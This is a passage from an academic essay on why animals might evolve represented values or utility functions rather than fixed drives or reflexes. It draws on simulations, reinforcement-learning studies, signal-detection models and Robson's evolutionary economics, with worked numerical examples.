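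A defender of drives could reply that animals simplify their choices by switching between broad modes, such as foraging, defending a territory or competing for mates. Spurrett agrees that many animals do something like this, but he thinks preferences would still be useful both within and between modes. Within a mode, a brooding herring gull prefers some eggs to others, depending on their size, shape, position, colour and texture. Between modes, an animal has to decide when to switch. A foraging animal might flee once danger passes a certain threshold, but that threshold would have to rise with hunger, because very hungry animals often accept risks that well-fed ones avoid. Spurrett takes this to suggest that animals trade food against safety, but they might do so through separate comparisons rather than one system that ranks everything they could do.

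He also objects that fixed orders "leave money on the table". If even the smallest amount of one good outweighs any amount of another, the animal can never give up a little of the first for a lot of the second. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering, because dictionaries order words this way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same. An animal that puts avoiding predators strictly first will stay in its burrow until it starves if leaving always adds some risk of attack. It also violates the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. No assignment of utilities fits its choices, because it ranks a safe meal above going hungry and going hungry above a fatal attack, but would not accept even a tiny chance of the attack in exchange for a near-certain meal.

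Real animals can hardly follow an order this strict, and it would be uncharitable to read Sterelny as saying that they do. A drive might switch off once the animal has roughly met the need, or it might vary in strength. Spurrett suggests that if drives represent the strength of needs, he and Sterelny may be describing much the same states in different words. Their accounts would still differ over the fixed order, which lets one drive override another without the animal comparing what is at stake.

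### A choice that no single drive would make

In an invented example, an animal can visit only one of three places before dark. At present a unit of water is worth 3 to it, a unit of energy is worth 2, and death has a value of −100. Each place has a different risk of death.

| Option | Water | Energy | Risk of death | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
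| Seeds | 0 | 3 | 0.01 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Fruit | 3 | 2 | 0.02 | 13 − 2 = 11 |

An animal that compares expected values goes to the fruit. An animal with a fixed order of priorities goes to the pool if thirst comes first, because the pool has the most water. If hunger or fear comes first, it goes to the seeds, which have the most energy and are also the safest option. Each drive has a single best option, so the first drive always settles the choice, and the animal never goes to the fruit. It ends up 4 units worse off at the pool and 6 units worse off at the seeds.

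The result does not depend much on the exact value of water. If the value of energy stays at 2, the fruit is the best choice whenever a unit of water is worth between 1 and 7. The seeds are best below that range, and the pool is best above it. So obeying a single drive works well when one need is extreme, which may be when it matters most. It works badly over the wide middle range, where the animal is moderately short of several things.

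A cleverer order of priorities could get this choice right. Suppose the animal first rules out any place with a risk above 0.03, then goes to the remaining place with the most water. It will choose the fruit. But it will also choose the fruit when water is worth only 0.5 and the seeds would be better, or when water is worth 10 and the pool would be better. To avoid these mistakes, the animal would have to change the cut-off and the order as its needs changed, which would be an indirect way of taking account of amounts.

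The example also depends on an option that serves two needs fairly well. If every place offered only one good, at the same risk, an animal that followed its strongest drive would lose much less, provided the drive reflected both its need and what was on offer. Most food contains water, which suggests that choices like the one about the fruit are not rare for real animals, but how often they occur is an empirical question.

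### Can one drive win without silencing the rest?

Sterelny did not think that drives explain all behaviour. He thought that hominids, and perhaps a few other animals, also have preferences, by which he meant something closer to desires: states that represent goals and allow the animal to plan. As Spurrett reports, he listed several advantages of having them:

- Motivation no longer depends on immediate feelings of reward.
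- Decisions become more efficient when the animal has many behaviours to choose from.
- The animal needs fewer motivational states.
- It can resolve a conflict without letting one motive take over completely.
- It can cope with changing needs, including needs that its ancestors never had.

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that preferences and drives are so clearly separate. Even sophisticated desires may need feelings to move us to act. He cites patients studied by the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had lost their emotional reactions to real and imagined situations. One of them could think about an everyday choice for half an hour without making it. Drives, like preferences, can also aim at changes in the outside world. The male sex drive, for example, aims at fertilisation and not just at lowering a hormone level. And many birds and mammals can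 learn new wants. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value reaching the landmark, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement.

The fourth feature is the most relevant here. Sterelny was interested in behaviour that shows several motives at once. Mating chimpanzees sometimes suppress their cries, apparently to avoid detection, and sparrows call others to join them before feeding at a risky site. He thought a system in which the strongest drive takes complete control could not produce this behaviour. Papineau replies that one drive needs complete control only when an animal's motives call for incompatible behaviour. An animal that can eat and watch for predators at the same time can do both. When the motives are incompatible in this way, he sees no alternative to letting one of them win.

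That last step does not follow, because several drives can jointly determine a single action. The animal in the example can go to only one place, but its thirst, hunger and fear can all count towards the choice, and if they do, it goes to the fruit. The relevant comparison is therefore between designs that first choose a drive and then an action to serve it, and designs that let every drive contribute to the value of every action.

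### Tyrrell's simulated animals

Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, tested designs of both kinds in a computer simulation. His simulated animal had to find food, water and mates, keep its temperature steady and its fur or feathers clean, avoid predators and other hazards, and sleep in its den at night. It could perform only one action at a time. None of the designs involved learning. Tyrrell averaged the animal's lifetime genetic fitness for each design over 6,600 lives, spread across four versions of the environment.

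| Design | How it chooses an action | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Combined preferences | All the needs contribute to the score of each action, and the top action wins | 8.31 |
| Drives | The strongest drive wins and picks an action to serve it | 6.23 |
| Switching hierarchy | One option wins at each level, from broad need down to action | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's reservoirs | Motivation builds up over time, like water behind a valve | 2.71 |
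| Maes's network | Activation spreads between possible actions, using yes-or-no sensors | 0.25 |

The combined design, which Tyrrell developed from work by the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton, scored about a third more than the drives. Tyrrell attributes part of its advantage to "compromise candidates", actions that are the best overall but not the best for any one need. In one example, an animal has a hazard on one side and food on another. An animal that considers only the hazard runs directly away from it, but one that also considers its need for food heads for the food, which still takes it away from the hazard.

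However, the advantage was larger in some versions of the environment than in others. In one version, the combined design scored 13.38 and the drives 8.78. In another, the combined design scored 3.61, the switching hierarchy 3.48 and the drives 3.29, and the gap between the first two could be due to chance. Tyrrell warns that small differences mean little, because some details of the test were arbitrary.

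Simply adding up preferences did not work. In Tyrrell's first version of the combined design, so many needs added to the preference for moving that the animal moved all the time, never ate, drank or mated, and always had a fitness of zero. He fixed this by changing the rule for combining preferences and by lowering the scores of actions whose rewards were distant or uncertain. For example, heading for a remembered water hole scored lower because a predator or a mate might interrupt the journey. The successful version therefore partly accounted for the probability of a reward, as a calculation of expected utility would, although it did not carry out that calculation.

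Unlike a fixed order of priorities, the drives in this experiment varied in strength, and the animal compared them. Tyrrell explains that if their strength depended only on the animal's deficits, an equally hungry and thirsty animal could go back and forth between food and water, taking a little of each and wasting most of its time travelling. He prevented this by making the drive for water stronger when water was near as well as when the animal was short of it. So even the drives combined need and opportunity in a single number. The experiment supports comparing actions rather than whole drives, but Tyrrell did not test an order of priorities that ignored how strong the drives were.

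Bryson's later paper, *hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*, reports that a hierarchical reactive system outperformed fully parallel ones in the same environment. A well-designed hierarchy can evidently make up for considering fewer things at once, so Tyrrell's ranking partly reflects how well he built each design.

### Separate learners for separate needs

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022), a more recent study of learning agents, seems at first to count against a common scale. It compared two agents that each had to keep four internal quantities, such as water and glucose, close to a target level. The levels fell slowly, and the agents raised them by moving around a grid where each resource was concentrated in a different place. One agent was a single neural network that learned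 action values from one reward, which measured how much each step reduced its needs overall. The other had four networks, each learning from a reward for just one need. Each agent had about 1.1 million parameters in total.

The agent with separate learners did better. Learning agents usually have to begin with a period of random moves to discover what is available. The single network needed a carefully chosen period, while the separate learners matched or beat the best single networks with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the separate learners explored without being forced to, because whenever one learner controlled the agent's move, it took the others to places they would not have chosen. The agent with separate learners also reached its targets sooner. Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed one of the four levels at 20, four times its target. The single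 network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the separate learners kept them steady.

Some of the difference may come from the rewards, which gave the two agents slightly different goals. With the settings used, each separate learner was trained to reduce the square of its own shortfall or excess. The single network was trained to reduce the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all the shortfalls and excesses, which gives relatively more weight to whichever need is most pressing.

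In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (PNAS, 2023), Dulberg and colleagues again reported that separate learners did better than a single one. They suggest that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves". According to a review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the sub-agents each learn their own need independently and "compete at the action selection stage".

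If separate learners do better, an agent need not combine all its needs into a single reward before it learns, and it may be better off not doing so. This counts against one way of using a common scale, but the 2022 agent still used such a scale to choose its actions. It added up the four learners' values for each possible move and, apart from an occasional random move, took the one with the highest total. Those totals made sense only because the experimenters had given all four learners the same reward formula and target level. If they had multiplied the rewards for water by a hundred, the water learner would nearly always have determined the agent's choice, and the agent would in effect have had a fixed order of priorities with thirst at the top.

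## When do represented values repay their cost?

An animal that represents values has to grow the necessary cells, keep them supplied with energy, and sometimes act later because choosing takes time. As Spurrett accepts, the gain from better choices has to outweigh these disadvantages. The simplest version of this trade-off involves an animal that represents no values and either responds to a single cue or ignores it.

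### When to follow a cue

Suppose the environment is always in one of two states, and each state calls for a different response. The commoner state has probability $p$. The right response is worth $V$ and the wrong one is worth nothing. An inflexible animal always gives the response that suits the commoner state, so it earns $pV$ on average. A flexible animal follows a cue that indicates the true state with probability $q$, whichever state that is, and pays a cost $c$ for the sense organs and nerves it needs. It earns $qV - c$. Flexibility therefore pays when

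$$q - p > \frac{c}{V}$$

For example, take a cue that is right 80% of the time, with $V = 10$ and $c = 1$. The flexible animal gets 7 on average. If the more common state has a probability of 0.6, the inflexible animal gets only 6, so flexibility is better. If that probability is 0.85, the inflexible animal gets 8.5 and does better by ignoring the cue. It would do better even if $c$ were 0, because assuming the more common state is right 85% of the time, while following the cue is right only 80% of the time.

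In *Adaptive plasticity*, a chapter of his book on complexity, Godfrey-Smith (1996) asks when an organism should act on imperfect information and when it should do the same thing "come what may". He counts only the costs of wrong decisions, which amounts to setting $c$ to zero. In the next chapter, *The signal detection model* (1996), he adds a cost for the mechanisms that make flexibility possible and lets the organism influence how reliable its cues are.

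In *The adaptive advantage of learning and a priori prejudice*, Sober (1994) compares similar strategies for an animal that meets a tiger. The animal could judge whether the tiger is dangerous from a cue, such as whether it is wagging its tail, or it could hold the prejudice that every tiger is dangerous. The simple inequality can give the wrong answer here, because mistaking a dangerous tiger for a safe one is much worse than the reverse.

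Suppose that 40% of tigers are dangerous. Fleeing from a dangerous one is worth 100 to the animal, and staying near a harmless one is worth 10, because the animal can go on feeding. If it always flees, it gets an average of 0.4 × 100 = 40. If it follows a cue with 80% accuracy, it gets an average of 0.8 × (40 + 6) = 36.8, even if the cue is free. Following the cue does worse, although the cue is right more often than any fixed guess, because it misses one dangerous tiger in five.

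The animal can do better if the cue varies in strength and the animal stays only when the signs of safety are strong. In the standard model of signal detection, the strength of the cue follows a bell curve, centred higher when there is danger. With the same sense organs and the best possible threshold, the animal would miss about 2% of dangerous tigers and stay near 39% of harmless ones. Its payoff would then be about 41.3, which is enough to make up for machinery that lowers the payoff by 1, but not by 2.

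*Is the Mind an Adaptation for Coping with Environmental Complexity?* (Sober, 1997) addresses the general question in Godfrey-Smith's thesis. In the simple model above, the answer depends on the accuracy of the animal's cues, the stakes and the resources the machinery uses, as well as on how much the world varies.

### Does complexity favour cognition?

Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, built a model to find out when animals that use information can invade a population that ignores it. Their main example is a jellyfish that feels ambiguous touches, some of which come from predators. The jellyfish that ignore information swim briskly all the time, which protects them but wastes energy. A mutant swims away only when a touch is strong enough. Both its threshold and the quality of its touch sensors can evolve, and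 better sensors use more energy. (Sensors can be expensive. A blowfly's retina uses 8% of its energy.)

Write $p$ for the probability that a predator is present, $D$ for the harm from failing to flee a predator, and $S$ for the saving from not fleeing when there is none. If the mutant misses a fraction $m$ of predators and has false alarms a fraction $f$ of the time when no predator is there, it can invade when

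$$S(1-p)(1-f) - Dpm > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of its sensors. The first term is the energy it saves by staying calm at the right times, and the second is what it loses by missing predators. If the stakes are equal ($S = D = V$) and the cue is equally accurate in both states, this reduces to $q - p > c/V$.

Turner and colleagues define complexity as the ratio $S(1-p)/Dp$. It is close to 1 when both kinds of error matter about equally, and close to 0 when only missed predators matter. In the tiger example it is 6/40, or 0.15. They found that mutants could invade with a wider range of sensors and thresholds when complexity was higher. When it was lower, mutants generally had to be biased towards fleeing, but those with the right bias could invade even with poor sensors.

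The effect of a change could also depend on what had evolved before it. In one case, doubling the harm from missing a predator reduced complexity from 0.86 to 0.43. Populations whose sensors and thresholds were already good enough then evolved better sensors. In the other populations, the jellyfish that ignored information took over again.

These jellyfish don't need preferences. Selection adjusts the threshold to suit the average stakes, so nothing inside them has to represent those stakes. But the model leaves out the animal's changing internal state. If missing a meal mattered much more on some days than on others, a fixed threshold would often be wrong, and the animal could gain from a preference that tracked the difference.

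Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, showed that learning can evolve even if conditions don't change between generations, as long as an animal has to deal with too many different stimuli in its life to have an inborn response to each. They use the number of these stimuli as their measure of complexity. Earlier theorists had generally thought that learning evolves only if conditions change between generations.

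Their animal has $m$ slots in its memory. Each slot can hold an inborn response to one stimulus, which is always correct, or stay free for responses that the animal learns and later forgets. There are $N$ stimuli altogether, but the animal meets them in blocks of $B$, such as the plants and rivals at one feeding site. At each step, it moves on to a newly drawn block with probability $s$. Write $C$, $L$ and $U$ for the payoffs from a correct response, a learned response and a random one. An animal with one free slot can invade a population with none when

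$$R(N - m + 1)(L - U) > C - U, \quad \text{where } R = \frac{s}{N} + \frac{1-s}{B}$$

$R$ is the chance of meeting the same stimulus twice in a row, which is the only time a single free slot helps. The left side is the gain from learning across all the stimuli for which the animal has no inborn response. The right side is the loss from giving up one inborn response.

Suppose there are 20 slots, the payoffs are 10, 5.5 and 1, each block contains 20 stimuli, and the animal moves to a new block with probability 0.1. With 40 stimuli in total, the left side is about 4.5 and the right side is 9, so learning cannot invade. With 400 stimuli, the left side is about 78 and learning invades easily. But if the animal meets all 400 in a single block, the left side falls to about 4.3, because it rarely meets the same stimulus twice in a row. So learning requires an environment that is complex overall but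 fairly predictable over short periods.

Some evidence from real organisms suggests that environmental complexity goes with more elaborate control. In *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, Lyon reports that microbiologists already use the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome to indicate how complex its ecology is, but that the number alone is not always a reliable guide to how complex its behaviour is.

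This work supports the claim that complexity can favour flexible behaviour, but an animal can be flexible without representing values. Dridi and Lehmann's animals learn links between stimuli and actions, which form a policy, and they may not represent how good any action is. To be worth having, values must do better than the best policy the animal could have without them. Suppose simple responses are right with probability $q_r$, and comparing values would raise this to $q_v$ at an extra cost of $c_v$. If all mistakes are equally bad, values pay when

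$$(q_v - q_r)V > c_v$$

If $V$ is 10 and represented values improve accuracy from 0.8 to 0.95, they repay a cost of up to 1.5. If simple responses already have an accuracy of 0.95, even perfect values would repay a cost of at most 0.5.

### Schulz's argument from efficiency

The philosopher Armin Schulz thinks representations may be worth having even if they don't improve an animal's choices. In *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2010), he objected that Sterelny and Godfrey-Smith underestimate reflexes. He argued that an animal driven by reflexes can be just as flexible as one with beliefs and desires, so the advantage of beliefs and desires must be that they make the same behaviour easier to produce. In the last inequality, $q_v$ may equal $q_r$, but $c_v$ could be negative.

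Schulz applied this argument to desires in *The benefits of rule following* (2013) and developed it further in his 2018 book *Efficient Cognition*. *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, which summarises part of the book, divides the argument between belief-like and desire-like representations. Belief-like representations save effort by grouping stimuli. Schulz's example is an ape deciding whether to join a coalition. Another ape might invite it with a hand gesture or an eye movement, and the coalition might contain five high-ranking apes or seven low-ranking ones. An ape that relied on reflexes would need a separate link from each of these perceptions to joining. An ape that first represented "an attractive coalition" and "an invitation" would need only one link, from the combination of the two to joining.

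An animal with desire-like representations might not need a stored response for each situation. An ape, for example, might work out whether to join a coalition from the coalition's size and its own place in the hierarchy. If conditions changed, it might have to revise only this calculation rather than many separate links between perceptions and responses. Schulz accepts that the calculation is slower and demands more attention than a reflex. He therefore expects it to be worthwhile when the right response depends on more than a few perceptions, the animal can compute that response fairly easily, and the environment changes fairly often.

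Schulz's desire-like states represent goals, or what the agent ought to do, so they differ slightly from Spurrett's preferences. But an agent can also compute its responses from stored values, so Schulz's argument might apply to preferences too. Whether computing responses this way saves anything depends on what the agent would have to store.

### Counting what an agent has to store

Suppose an agent has eight possible actions and ten yes/no cues, such as whether it is thirsty or can smell a predator. The cues can occur in $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations. A complete table of responses lists one action for each combination. Specifying one of eight actions takes three bits, so the table takes 3,072 bits.

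A complete table of action values is larger, because it needs a number for every action in every situation. The agent could avoid this if the cues made separate contributions to the value of each action. It could then store, for each action, one starting value and ten adjustments, one for each cue. To choose, it would add up the adjustments for the cues that were present and take the action with the highest total. With eight bits for each number, the options compare as follows:

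| What the agent stores | Entries | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A response for each situation | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| A value for each action in each situation | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| An additive rule for values | 88 | 704 |

The additive rule takes less than a quarter of the space of the response table, and the advantage grows quickly with the number of cues. An eleventh cue would double the size of the table but add only eight numbers to the additive rule. The saving also depends on how precisely each number is stored. At 32 bits per number, the additive rule would need 2,816 bits and save very little with ten cues.

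Representing values saves space only when the values follow a regular pattern, because the full table of values is over twenty times the size of the response table. If the best responses follow a regular pattern instead, the agent can use that and store no values. For example, "hide if there is a predator, otherwise graze" covers all 1,024 situations in one line. The additive rule is most useful when many small considerations add up, so that the values follow a simple pattern but the best action does not.

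However, cues often interact. Suppose red berries are safe in summer and poisonous in autumn, while green berries are poisonous in summer and safe in autumn. A rule that adds a value for colour to a value for season cannot rank eating above leaving the berries in both safe cases and below it in both poisonous ones. Each pair of cases includes both colours and both seasons, so the rule gives the two pairs the same total value. But if leaving the berries is always worth zero, the total for eating should be positive for the safe pair and negative for the poisonous pair.

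The agent could deal with the berries by storing an extra number for the combination of redness and summer. A few exceptions like this would take up little space. But ten cues form 45 pairs, and if every pair interacted for every action, the rule would need 448 numbers, or 3,584 bits, which is more than the response table takes up. If every combination of cues could have its own effect, the agent would again need 8,192 numbers.

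The same regularity explains why an agent with an additive rule might adapt faster. Suppose a rustling sound that used to mean wind now means a predator. The agent would have to change at most eight numbers, one for each action. An agent with a response table might have to change its response in all 512 situations that include the sound. But if just one combination of cues changed its meaning, the table would be easier to correct, because the agent could change only that entry.

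### When actions have simple effects but complicated values

An agent could instead store what its actions lead to and how good the results are, and work out an action's value when needed. Schulz may have something closer to this in mind when he describes animals that compute their responses from goals. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) showed that this approach can save an enormous amount of storage.

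In one constructed environment, the state is a number between 0 and 1. One action doubles the number and drops any whole part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. The other does the same but also adds a tiny amount, $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to care about. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the number is at least a half, minus a small penalty if it takes the second action.

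Doubling the number moves each of its binary digits one place to the left, and the reward depends on the first digit. Apart from carrying, the agent's choice affects only a digit $H$ places along, which takes about $H$ steps to reach the front. The best choice therefore depends on digit $H + 1$ of the current number. As the number increases from 0 to 1, this digit switches back and forth, dividing the range into $2^{H+1}$ stretches, or 2,048 if $H$ is 10. The graph of each action's effect has at most three straight pieces, but the best policy has all of these stretches, and the graph of the best achievable value is a fractal.

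Dong and colleagues also generated environments at random to test whether their example was unusual. The effects of the actions had at most four straight pieces, and the agent had to look ten steps ahead. The best policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of 1,000 fully random environments, and more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of the environments they designed to fluctuate more. In one environment, the best policy had 765 pieces and its action values had about 40,000. Large neural networks trained to estimate the values directly did not find a near-optimal policy, but an agent that combined such estimates with three steps of planning did.

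They did not find a realistic environment with this problem. In the simulated walking and manipulation tasks they tried, sufficiently large networks seemed able to represent good enough values. They also point out that values can instead be simpler than the environment, when much of it is hard to predict but has no effect on the agent's rewards. For example, an animal can know that drinking from a pond is worthwhile without predicting every ripple.

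In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) described a class of environments in which simple circuits of fixed depth can represent both the rules of the environment and the best policy, but calculating the exact values is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. For instance, if taking an extra tool on a journey can only help, an agent should take it, although it might be very hard to calculate how much the tool is worth. In another class, the rules are still simple, but the best policy and its values are both much harder to represent.

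There is no general reason to expect stored values to be the most compact option. An agent that works out values as it needs them still represents them when it chooses, but it uses less storage and more time. With eight actions to choose from at each step, it would have to check 512 sequences to look three steps ahead and 32,768 to look five steps ahead, unless it could skip most of them.

### Are the costs of reflexes and computation comparable?

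In a review of Schulz's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Zoe Drayson objects that he compares different kinds of cost as if they were the same. Schulz describes an organism without representations as having 16 behavioural dispositions "to store and consider", and argues that representations could reduce the number to eight. But if an organism is driven by reflexes, the list of dispositions is an observer's description of its wiring, not something the organism stores or considers. The wiring uses energy, but it is unclear how to compare this with the cost of storing and using representations.

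She makes a similar point about adapting to change. Schulz says that changing each disposition in a table takes attention and concentration as well as time and energy. But it is hard to see why an organism would need to pay attention for its reflexes to change.

Drayson's objection also applies to the count of bits above. A computer would need 3,072 bits for a full table of responses, but an animal might produce the same responses with a few well-placed connections. One link covers every situation in which the cockroach feels a gust of air, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each. The structure of an animal's body can also help produce the right response. Drayson cites Barbara Webb's research on how a female cricket finds a chirping male. The positions of her hearing organs produce patterns in the sound that guide her towards him, without any internal representations. We could not work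 out what resources this arrangement requires by counting stored responses.

Schulz also argues that representations make brains more efficient, citing synaptic pruning, the loss of connections between neurons as a mammal develops. Drayson replies that fewer connections make a brain more efficient only if the energy saved outweighs any loss of performance or speed. Even then, the benefit depends on what the animal can do with the energy. Growing a larger body, for example, would help only if there was enough food to maintain it.

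A reader of Schulz's summary raised a related worry about where reflexes end and representations begin, pointing out that even reflexes usually involve several layers of processing. Schulz replied that his account could work if perception and cognition differed only in degree, in which case reflexive and representational decisions would also differ only in degree. This makes his account less dependent on a sharp boundary, but it doesn't provide a common measure for the costs of the two kinds of decisions.

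In principle, what an animal gains and loses by representing values can be measured in fitness. For a sensor, Turner and colleagues count the fitness an animal loses by diverting energy from other uses. To apply this measure to represented values, researchers would have to compare the energy use, delays and mistakes of animals that have different designs but face the same choices. Schulz gives reasons to expect that animals with representations would sometimes do better, but he does not measure how much better.

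The objection is more serious for Schulz than for Spurrett, because Schulz's argument is only about the resources used to produce behaviour. Spurrett can also appeal to the food, water and safety that an animal gains from better choices, although he too would need such measurements.

### Speed, urgency and rate of change

Representing values can be a disadvantage even if the machinery uses no extra resources, because comparing them may take time. Suppose a predator attacks, and a successful escape is worth 100 and a failed one 0. A reflex picks the right way to run 80% of the time and starts the animal moving at once, so it is worth 80. Comparing values would pick the right way 95% of the time, but because of the delay the animal would escape on only 80% of those occasions, so the comparison is worth 76. If the animal were instead choosing where to graze, the delay would do almost no harm,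 and comparing values would be better than the reflex.

High stakes therefore make the fixed cost $c_v$ easier to repay, since it is smaller relative to $V$. But the choices with the highest stakes, such as how to escape an attack, are often also the most urgent, which leaves less time to compare values. An animal can use a reflex for these choices and compare values when it has more time. This is consistent with Spurrett's view that preferences may cover only part of what an animal does.

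The net benefit also depends on how often the animal uses the system, because brain tissue needs energy even when the animal has nothing to decide. If a system of values uses 30 units of energy a day and improves each choice by an average of 1.5 units, it produces a net gain only if the animal makes more than 20 such choices a day. A large behavioural repertoire helps if the same system can serve many kinds of choice, whereas a system that could only compare nesting sites would go unused for most of the year.

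How useful learned values are depends on how fast the environment changes. If the best responses stay the same for many generations, selection can build them in, and the animal may gain little from working them out. If they change too fast, learned values will be out of date. The learning agent in the lottery example moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result. After a sudden change in the true value, it would take about 22 trials to close 90% of the gap between its estimate and the new value. If the true value changed every five trials, the agent would close only about 41% of the gap before the next change. It could learn faster by taking larger steps, but then each lucky or unlucky result would shift its estimate more.

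An animal that keeps track of its needs separately from what each place offers does not have to relearn anything when only its needs change. If the animal choosing between the pool, the seeds and the fruit became much thirstier, it could go straight to the pool using what it already knew. An animal with a table of responses could make the same switch only if selection or experience had already given it the right response for that level of thirst. Selection cannot provide responses to situations that none of the animal's ancestors faced.

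## Why would selection supply goals and leave the choice of action to the agent?

Selection can prepare an animal for a new situation if the situation contains things that its ancestors met. A bird in an unfamiliar valley, for example, may find sugar, which its ancestors also ate. Several economists use this idea to explain why utility functions exist. They argue that the successes and failures of an animal's ancestors are good evidence about which outcomes are worth having, while the animal is in a better position to find out how to get them.

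The argument borrows a model from the theory of the firm. An owner (the principal) cannot see everything a manager (the agent) sees, so writes a contract that rewards good results and leaves the daily decisions to the manager. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, credit Ken Binmore with applying this model to evolution in 1994. Nature is the principal, the individual is the agent, and a utility function takes the place of the contract.

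Nature as a designer is a metaphor. Robson and Samuelson (2011) explain in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* that animals actually inherit different utility functions, and the functions that lead to the most offspring spread. Asking what a designer would choose is a quick way to work out where that process ends.

### What ancestors can teach and what they cannot

In Robson and Robalino's simplest model, an animal divides its time among several foods and chooses a place to look for each. Write $\pi_i$ for the share of time it spends on food $i$, and $p_i$ for the chance of finding that food at the chosen place. The animal produces offspring at a rate of

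$$\lambda(\pi_1p_1, \pi_2p_2, \dots)$$

where $\lambda$ is a function that increases with the supply of each food. If the chances stayed the same for long enough, selection could fix both the places and the time shares, and the animal would have nothing to decide. If the chances change too quickly for that but the animal can observe them, one way to get the best result is to give the animal $\lambda$ as its utility function and the motivation to maximise it.

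Suppose there are two foods, fruit and nuts, and the offspring rate $\lambda$ is the square root of the fruit supply plus the square root of the nut supply. For generations, the chance of finding either food at its usual place has been 0.5, so selection has fixed an even split of time, which gives a rate of 1. Then the fruit moves. The chance of finding it is now 0.05 at the old place and 0.8 at a new one, while the chance of finding nuts falls to 0.2. An animal that keeps the old routine has a rate of about 0.47. An animal that maximises $\lambda$ goes to the new place, spends 80% of its time on fruit, and keeps its rate at 1.

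But an animal could do equally well with two inherited rules: look for each food where it is most plentiful, and divide its time in proportion to the chances of success. In this example, those rules always give the best result, although an animal following them would have no internal state that represented the offspring rate. So the model shows that selection should leave some decisions to the individual, but not that the individual must represent utility to make them.

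### Robson's model of unfamiliar choices

*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) considers an agent facing a two-armed bandit, which is like a slot machine with two levers that pay out differently. As *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) summarises it, each pull gives the agent some level of consumption, which leads to a certain rate of producing offspring. The agent can pull the levers many times, but it starts out knowing nothing about how either one pays.

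Robson showed that an agent can do as well as possible by following a simple rule of thumb, provided the rule uses the right utility function. The agent needs no beliefs about probabilities. For example, it could try both levers many times, convert each payout into utility, and settle on the lever with the higher average utility.

Converting food into offspring before averaging can change which action is best. Suppose one lever always gives 4 units of food, while another gives 0 or 10 with equal chances. Suppose also that the offspring rate is the square root of the food. The second lever gives more food on average, 5 units, but its average offspring rate is only about 1.6, compared with 2 for the first. An agent that averaged food would choose the wrong lever. Selection can build in the conversion because the effect of food on reproduction has stayed much the same, even though the levers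 are new.

Robson also proved a converse: any rule that does as well as possible whatever the levers yield must have this precise utility function "implicit, in a revealed preference sense". This result concerns the agent's choices, so it shows only that the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

Still, the result restricts the mechanism. No stored list of responses could cover every possible pair of levers, so the agent must learn from earlier pulls. It must learn as if 10 units of food were about 1.6 times as good as 4 units, not 2.5 times. That suggests an internal evaluation of outcomes, but the agent need not attach a value to each lever. It could use each payout just to strengthen or weaken its tendency to pull that lever again.

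This argument holds only if the value of each outcome stays stable over many generations while the ways of obtaining it change, and if the agent has enough trials to learn from. Risks must also be independent across individuals, because selection can favour choices that depart from expected utility when risks affect everyone at once.

### Did our ancestors face slot machines?

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen examines these assumptions. He first defends Robson against the charge of circularly using economic theory to justify economic theory. Vromen points out that Robson could have found that some other way of making decisions produced more offspring.

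He himself objects that Robson offers no evidence that our ancestors faced anything like the bandit problem. He says that if human emotions evolved to solve it, they presumably did so more than twenty thousand years ago, and he finds it hard to believe that repeated gambles with new options are a good model of life then. He also notes that other theorists cite novelty to explain why intelligence evolved, without assuming that intelligent behaviour means maximising a utility function.

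The first objection is weaker if utility is much older than humans. Robson writes about our distant ancestors, and he points to reward centres in parts of the brain that evolved early. Any animal that moves between feeding sites of unknown quality has a problem somewhat like the bandit. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor gave great tits a choice between two food sources with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to gain information, and came within 5% of the highest possible payoff. This shows that some animals can solve such problems well, but not that utility functions evolved because of them.

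Vromen's other point is harder to answer, because an animal can be flexible without comparing utilities.

### Why value food and not only offspring?

Robson argues that an animal that valued only offspring could not learn which options produce the most, because no individual has enough offspring to learn from. On this account, selection makes animals value food as well, even though food contributes to fitness only by helping them survive and reproduce.

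Robson and Robalino give a small example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. An animal tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more offspring, and chooses at random if they tie. It commits to B, the worse option, a third of the time. If it tried each option five times, it would still choose B about 14% of the time.

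An animal that inherits a preference for A in effect uses the experience of many ancestors instead of its own. It always chooses A and has 5/3 offspring on average. An animal that experiments has 14/9, counting only the offspring it produces after it commits to a choice. The first type therefore has about 7% more offspring per generation, which would give it about twice as many descendants after ten generations.

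Robson compares this to the chess program Deep Blue. It could look only a limited number of moves ahead, so it scored positions by features such as the pieces left on the board. Such scores can be worked out by analysing many complete games. Food and safety would play a similar role in an animal's utility function, because they help to predict a result that is too distant to calculate.

### Filling the gaps in an agent's understanding

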